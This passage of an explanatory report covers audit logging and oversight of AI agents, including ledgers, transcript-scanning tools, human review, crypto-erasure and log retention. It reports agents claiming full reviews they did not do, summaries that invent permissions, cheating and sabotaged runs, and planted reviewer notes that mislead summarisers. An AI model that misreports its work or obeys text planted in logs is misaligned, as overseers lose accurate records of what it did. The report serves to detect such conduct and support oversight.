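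Stronger pruning also limits the questions investigators can ask. According to *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), causality-preserving reduction keeps the shape of the graph, so most detection programs still work on it. Dependence-preserving reduction removes more, and guarantees only that tracing backward and forward still reaches the right objects. A third kind keeps the relations that matter to an attack and drops those of harmless programs. *ProvG-Searcher* (2023) searches a graph for known attack patterns, and finds such reductions poorly suited to this because the patterns include ordinary local events that pruning removes. The shop should therefore prune only a working copy.

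An investigator who gets the graph from someone else's server also has to trust what the server returns. *vCause* (2026) adds hashes to the graph so the investigator can check whether the server added, deleted or changed a link in the returned causal history.

Tracing works less well inside an AI agent. The model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, so every earlier message is a possible cause of every later action. If the agent read 40 messages before requesting €740, the graph will have 40 arrows leading to the request. Investigators can use the graph to rule out anything the agent never saw, but not to tell which of the 40 messages influenced the request.

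### Writing a short record once and reusing it

A language model can shorten a log much further by describing it. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a description can replace the full log when an organisation checks old runs against a new rule. One model read each of 900 agent runs and, without knowing the rules, wrote a factual account of it, called a ledger, in about 1,100 tokens. A second model then checked each rule using only the ledger. Some rules forbade a single action, such as making a purchase, while others combined several facts, such as "do not email anyone the user did not mention".

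A ledger saves tokens when it is reused for several checks. In the longest set of runs, writing a ledger used about 32,000 tokens and each check of it about 2,000, while each check of the full run used about 30,000. Checking a single rule therefore uses slightly more tokens with a ledger than without one. Checking eight rules separately uses about 49,000 tokens with a ledger, compared with 240,000 without one.

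Judgements based on the short version were often more accurate too. The team set each reader to raise false alarms on at most 10 per cent of harmless runs and tested it on rules that combined several facts. A small model caught 60 per cent of violations when it read ledgers and 6 per cent when it read the full runs. A larger model reading the full runs caught 45 per cent. Adding the full log of actions to the ledger made the small model's judgements worse, probably because the relevant facts were harder to find. Stronger models may cope better with long logs, and the small one nearly caught up when it first had to list the relevant actions, but it then had to reread the whole run for every rule.

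The ledgers also lost evidence. In one, written to a fixed template, the model combined ten purchases into a single line and dropped the amount, so nobody could check whether the purchases stayed within a spending limit. Across 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, ledgers in that template kept the detail beside the action 30 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for free-form accounts. Some ledgers did not record whether the user or the agent had acted.

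Ledgers did worst when the evidence was inside long files or command outputs. In tests of agents operating a computer, a model reading full runs rated a sabotaged run as more suspicious than an innocent one 90 per cent of the time. With ledgers, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Ledgers also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as a ban on passing on private information. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the full runs, because every later check will miss any fact the ledger omits.

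A model may be unnecessary for simple rules. In customer-service tests, a script that listed each tool call with its amounts and addresses did slightly better than the ledgers on rules about a single action, partly because it had access to some calls that the ledger writer never received. But the script left out the users' messages and did no better than chance on rules that combined several facts.

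### Tools for reading agent transcripts

Organisations that test AI models already face this problem. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describe a review of 6,390 test runs. Many of the transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If every transcript had 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years, to read them all.

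AISI worked with the software group Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool that runs "scanners" over transcripts. Each scanner is a program or language model that looks for one kind of behaviour. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues used the tool in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026) to find out why a model had done unexpectedly badly in cybersecurity tests. Reading some transcripts by hand suggested that the model was refusing tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase them differently. The team then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

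The scanner chose the right category for 99 per cent of 400 transcripts. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the correct answers. A scanner for subtle deception would need its own test. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the test whenever the underlying model changes.

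The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used three models at once to look for cheating in its tests. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, justified it and cited the relevant messages by number (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). CAISI counted a case when the average score was at least 5.

Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce, can also group what it finds. For example, it can list every attempt to open a missing file, sort the attempts by cause and divide each group further, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes. In one investigation, the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on a set of tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49 per cent of the newer model's runs and 29 per cent of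 the older one's. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

An AI that analyses logs can also mislead its user by misreading data or picking unrepresentative examples, and the user cannot detect these errors from the finished report alone. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) therefore splits each analysis into steps that a person can inspect before and after they run. Query steps select runs with ordinary database commands. Reading steps pass those runs to a language model, which must cite the passages behind its claims. In a demonstration, the first step selected 200 successful runs from a programming test and the second had GPT-5.5 look for cheating. The analysis took about 15 minutes and found real cases of cheating. Someone would have to read some of the runs it had cleared to estimate how many cases it missed.

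In October 2026, AISI released Transect, another free tool, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### How summaries go wrong

A summary of the wardrobe refund might say, "The agent requested €740. The limit check refused, and a supervisor then approved the refund." Records support each statement, but the summary omits that the supervisor approved only €620, so it reads as approval of the full €740.

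A summariser can also invent a cause. The harness crashed less than two seconds after the approval, so a model might write that the approval caused the crash. The records show only that the crash followed the approval, and the error recorded in r4 is a lack of memory.

The agent under review is the riskiest summariser. *MCAIR* (2026) uses the term "agent completion unfaithfulness" for a final report that claims or strongly implies success when the record of the run does not support it. This is common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 59 to 96 per cent of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A program can catch this particular fault by comparing the required files with the files opened.

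Agents also summarise their own history when a long task no longer fits in the model's input, then continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) looked for rules in these summaries that the record did not support. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of summaries and an invented permission in 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. They read only summaries flagged by a rule-based filter, so the true rates may be higher. Invented permissions are more dangerous. If the refund agent's summary turns "a supervisor approved €620 for this order" into "refunds up to €620 are approved", the agent may go on to pay other customers without asking. The audit trail should keep both the summary and the history it replaced, so that an investigator can see where the false rule began.

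Text inside a log can also change what the summariser does. A customer or an agent could write, "Note for reviewers: a manager approved this by phone", and a model might report the approval as fact. This can also happen by accident. Dubois and colleagues found that some of their scanners began to carry out the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and reduced the problem by clearly marking where the transcript began and ended. Nagarajan and colleagues told their reader to ignore any instructions in the record, but they did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer.

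### Checking a summary against the records

The most useful safeguard is a link from each sentence to the records behind it. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes report content that is plainly absent, and that making them cite the passage reduces these false reports. A program can check that each cited record exists and contains the amount in the sentence. A person still has to judge whether the record supports the claim, since *Hearsay* showed that models tend to overrate their evidence. Totals should come from a database query, because a model may miscount.

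Links do not reveal omissions, so someone has to compare a random sample of all summaries, including those that report nothing unusual, with the full records. If a reviewer checks 300 and finds no serious omission, the shop can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its summaries have one. Sampling is much worse at finding rare violations. If 20 actions in a million break a rule, a reviewer would have to read about 150,000 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The shop can instead test its summariser as it tests its reviewers, by planting known violations in copies of old logs.

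The summariser should also be independent of the system it describes. NIST says that independent assessors of security controls do not assess their own work. By the same principle, the shop should not rely on the refund agent's account of its own refunds, and a different model, preferably from another company, should summarise them instead. If the shop is in dispute with its insurer, the insurer should run its own summariser on the original records, because the shop could otherwise choose the instructions that produce the most favourable account.

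### What a human overseer needs to see

A summary that arrives the next morning helps an auditor, but a supervisor who is supposed to stop a bad refund needs the facts before the money leaves. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do the following:

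- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties have been postponed to the same dates as the logging duty in Article 12.

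Psychologists have measured automation bias for decades. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

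Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

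Making people aware of the bias, as Article 14 requires, may not be enough. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Article 14 also normally requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This should work better than having them watch one screen together, provided the second person does not see the first one's answer.

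An overseer's display should therefore make it easy to disagree with the agent's recommendation. For the wardrobe, it could show the €740 request, the €500 limit, the wardrobe's price, and the customer's message and photograph. The supervisor would then enter an amount before seeing that recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the AI's advice did. People liked the most effective measures least, so the shop should probably keep them for large refunds.

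The display also has to be short, because a supervisor with 30 seconds for each refund can read only about 125 words. That leaves no room for a transcript, but each fact can link to its record. If the supervisor does not answer in time, the refund should stay on hold. The button that suspends the agent's refunds should be on the same screen.

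## How can an unchangeable record respect privacy and deletion rights?

A supervisor deciding on the wardrobe refund needs the customer's message and photograph, and an investigator may need them a year later. But the message may mention an illness, and the photograph may show the customer's living room. The agent's instructions may also describe the shop's fraud checks, which are a trade secret.

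The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the shop keep personal data only as long as it needs them. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data that a company needs for a legal claim. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the AI Act's current text, which leaves these rules in force. If the hash chain covers the text of the customer's message, erasing that text at the customer's request breaks the chain just as tampering would.

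The shop can avoid part of the problem by logging less. Finland's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-FI, advises organisations not to log identity codes, credit card numbers, passwords or the content of communication between people. A harness can easily strip out card numbers before it writes a record. Message content is harder to leave out, because a conversation is often the only evidence of why an agent acted.

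### Keeping the content outside the chain

Bindschaedler and colleagues split each event in their Agent Flight Recorder into a record and a payload. The record contains an event number, the time, the name of the tool and a hash of the payload. The payload is the content, such as the arguments of a tool call, and the recorder can encrypt it and store it elsewhere. The hash chain and the Merkle tree cover only the records. An auditor can therefore check that the shop logged a refund request at 10:42 and has not altered the record since, without learning the amount or reading the message. If the shop deletes the payload, its hash stays in the record and the auditor can still verify the chain.

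The aiAuthZ gateway, which approves or refuses agents' tool calls, works in a similar way. In Kodathala's design, when a record passes its retention date, a program clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain, but never deletes the row. The row's hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted text, so clearing that text leaves the chain intact. An auditor can still see that the gateway refused a request, and why.

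### Destroying a key instead of a record

Clearing a database field does not remove the copies in backups. If one copy is on write-once storage with a seven-year lock, the organization cannot delete it until the lock expires.

Encrypting each record with its own key solves this problem. To erase the customer's message, the shop destroys the 32-byte key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the locked one. This is called cryptographic erasure, or crypto-erasure.

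Kodathala uses the same term for aiAuthZ, but that gateway encrypts all its content under one master key, which the shop could not destroy without losing every other record. A backup made before the redaction would remain readable, so the shop would have to find and delete it.

The keys need backups too, because a disk failure could otherwise make the whole trail unreadable. But a backup also preserves keys that the shop has since destroyed. The shop should therefore keep its keys off write-once storage and replace the backups often. If each backup lasts 30 days, an erasure takes up to 30 days to complete.

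### Opening three records out of a thousand

Separate keys also let the shop show an auditor some records without the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the example of an auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand. Their recorder computes its keys in two steps:

- K(t) = HKDF(master, t), the key for batch t
- k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), i), the key for event i in that batch

HKDF is a standard function that derives many keys from one secret. The operator sends the auditor the three event keys. The auditor decrypts the three payloads, hashes each one and compares the result with the hash in its record, then checks that the record belongs to the anchored log. The operator therefore cannot substitute a more favorable message. Because nobody knows how to reverse HKDF, the three keys don't help the auditor decrypt the other 997 events.

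In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, anyone who obtains a batch key can open every event in that batch, which was 100 events in their tests. They concede that the scheme limits disclosure only in a cooperative audit, since a court could demand the batch key. They suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might eventually show that an event complied with a policy without revealing its content.

The auditor should choose which events to open, because an operator with something to hide would choose harmless ones. Auditors can select events only by their unencrypted fields, which include the tool's name and the time. They can find every refund in November, but not every refund above €500, because the amounts are encrypted. The shop could leave the amounts unencrypted, or the auditor could open a random sample.

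### Keys that can be computed again

Computed keys save storage but make erasure harder. If the shop destroys the key for the customer's message, it can compute it again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note this and say erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. But their recorder computes the batch key from the master secret, so destroying only the batch key doesn't erase the message either.

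| What the shop destroys | Can it still read the message? | What it must save first |
|---|---|---|
| The event key | Yes, by recomputing the key from the batch key | Nothing |
| The event key and the batch key | Yes, by recomputing both from the master secret | The other 99 event keys in the batch |
| All three, including the master secret | No | The same 99 event keys and every other batch key |

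The last option works because nobody can recover the master secret from the saved keys. However, the shop would have to repeat the procedure with a new master secret whenever it wanted to erase a later record.

Generating a random key for each record from the start is simpler. The shop's 200,000 daily records would need 6.4 megabytes of keys a day, or about 2.3 gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. The shop can still give an auditor three keys out of a thousand. To simplify erasure requests, it can encrypt each record's key under a second random key that belongs to the customer. Destroying the customer's key then erases all of that customer's records at once.

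### Guessing the content from its hash

A hash cannot be reversed, but someone can guess the content, hash the guess and compare the result with the stored hash. Suppose the shop has erased the arguments of the wardrobe refund but kept their SHA-256 hash. A person who knows the order number and the format only needs to try every amount. There are a million amounts from €0.01 to €10,000, and at the speeds Sharif gives for formatting and hashing a record, trying them all would take less than two minutes.

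The content fingerprints that aiAuthZ keeps after a redaction have this weakness when a message is short or predictable, such as "yes, go ahead". The Flight Recorder's payload hash has it too if an outsider knows most of the payload. European data-protection authorities generally treat hashes of personal data as pseudonymised data, which the GDPR still covers.

The remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

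h = SHA-256(salt ‖ content)

The shop encrypts the salt together with the content, under the same key. An auditor who receives the key can decrypt both and check the hash. Once the shop has destroyed the key, nobody can test a guess about the content against the hash, because they would also have to guess the salt's 32 random bytes. If the salt were stored unencrypted in the record, anyone with the record could read it and test guesses.

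### What remains after an erasure

Even without its content, a record may identify someone. For example, the order database links an entry showing a refund for order A-1093 at 10:42 to the customer. The shop can instead put a random reference in the audit trail, keep the link between that reference and the order in a separate table, and delete the link on request. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether crypto-erasure satisfies the GDPR, saying it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

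Destroying the shop's key does not affect any other copies of the content. The model's provider received the customer's message, the payment company has its own log, and a language model may have quoted the message in a summary. The shop therefore needs a list of every place it sends content.

Erasure also removes evidence that the auditor could use. If the shop destroys the refund amount along with the message, nobody can check whether the refund needed approval. The shop should therefore encrypt the fields that its rules depend on, such as the amount, the limit and the approver, separately from the conversation. It can then erase the conversation and keep the other fields for as long as it may need them in a dispute.

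A dishonest operator could also destroy an embarrassing record and claim that a customer had requested the deletion. The entry that aiAuthZ adds for each redaction would show when the record was erased. An auditor can then ask for the customer's request and check whether the erasure came just after an incident. If a dispute had already begun, the shop could probably have refused the request under the exception for legal claims.

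### How long must operators keep logs?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (Article 19) and deployers, the organisations that use them (Article 26), to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change this. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that the July 2026 amendments left these periods unchanged.

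Six months is short compared with the ten years that a provider must keep its technical documentation. A rejected job applicant may not suspect discrimination until eight months later, when the logs could already be gone. A provider would struggle to justify six months as suitable for a hiring system, but the Act does not specify a longer period. CEN's draft of prEN 18229-1 goes further, but only for irreversible harms.

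Under the AI Act, financial firms keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. One such law is the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, whose detailed rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024), require each firm to set a retention period that takes account of the logs' purpose. The EU's rules for investment firms are stricter about communications, requiring firms to keep call recordings and electronic messages about clients' orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

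| Rule | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems | As long as suits the purpose, and at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers' technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Draft prEN 18229-1 | Logs of systems that could cause irreversible harm | Until someone can identify the harm and its source |
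| EU digital resilience rules | Financial firms' logs | A period set by the firm |
| EU investment rules | Communications about clients' orders | Five years, or up to seven on request |

In one case the AI Act itself requires deletion. Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or another authority, and may request it up to 48 hours late. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. But they must also document every use in the police file, and the system's log must include the input data that led to a match. If the face images are encrypted and stored separately from the log entry, police can meet all these duties by destroying the key to the images and keeping the entry showing that a search took place.

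### Who may read the trail?

The shop's own staff need different parts of the trail. An engineer investigating a crash can work with times, error codes and software versions, while a supervisor reviewing a complaint needs the conversation. The shop should give each person keys only for the records they need, and log every key it releases.

Customers can demand a copy of their personal data under the GDPR. This doesn't entitle them to other customers' messages, and the shop may be able to withhold trade secrets such as its fraud checks. If the shop provides an inclusion proof, customers can also check that the copy matches the log.

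Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a regulator can ask the provider of a high-risk system for its logs. The regulator must give reasons for the request and keep what it receives confidential, and the provider only has to hand over logs under its control. If the logs are on a deployer's servers, the regulator will have to approach the deployer, which has its own duty to cooperate. The regulator will also need the keys to check any encrypted content.

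Outside auditors and insurers usually get access by contract. According to VDE, the draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 lets third parties see logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them later. Deletion matters because an auditor who has decrypted a message still has the decrypted copy after the shop destroys the key.

### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

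A court can override an operator's deletion policy. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers later joined. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the case concerns using millions of news articles to build AI systems. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how often it reproduced their articles.

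On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that the order disregarded users' privacy based on speculation, according to a further order of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). District judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those already saved under the order.

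The parties also disagreed about which chats the publishers could see. The publishers first asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search for the publishers' works and hand over only the matching chats. Wang rejected this, partly because chats that contain no copied articles are also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein affirmed the decision in January 2026.

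Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their chats to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists three safeguards that the court found adequate: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who could see the logs. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

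In July the publishers, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting billions of conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete chats after the preservation order. They also say it left the 20 million logs "unusable" by removing so much from them. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, and to instruct the jury accordingly. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (24matins, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November.

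An operator that destroys keys on a schedule therefore needs to be able to place a legal hold, which suspends the schedule when a lawsuit begins. If the shop had one key for each month, a dispute about a single refund would force it to keep every customer's messages from that month. With a key for each record, it can keep the disputed conversation and let the others expire. The audit trail should record when the hold began, which records it covers and who lifted it.
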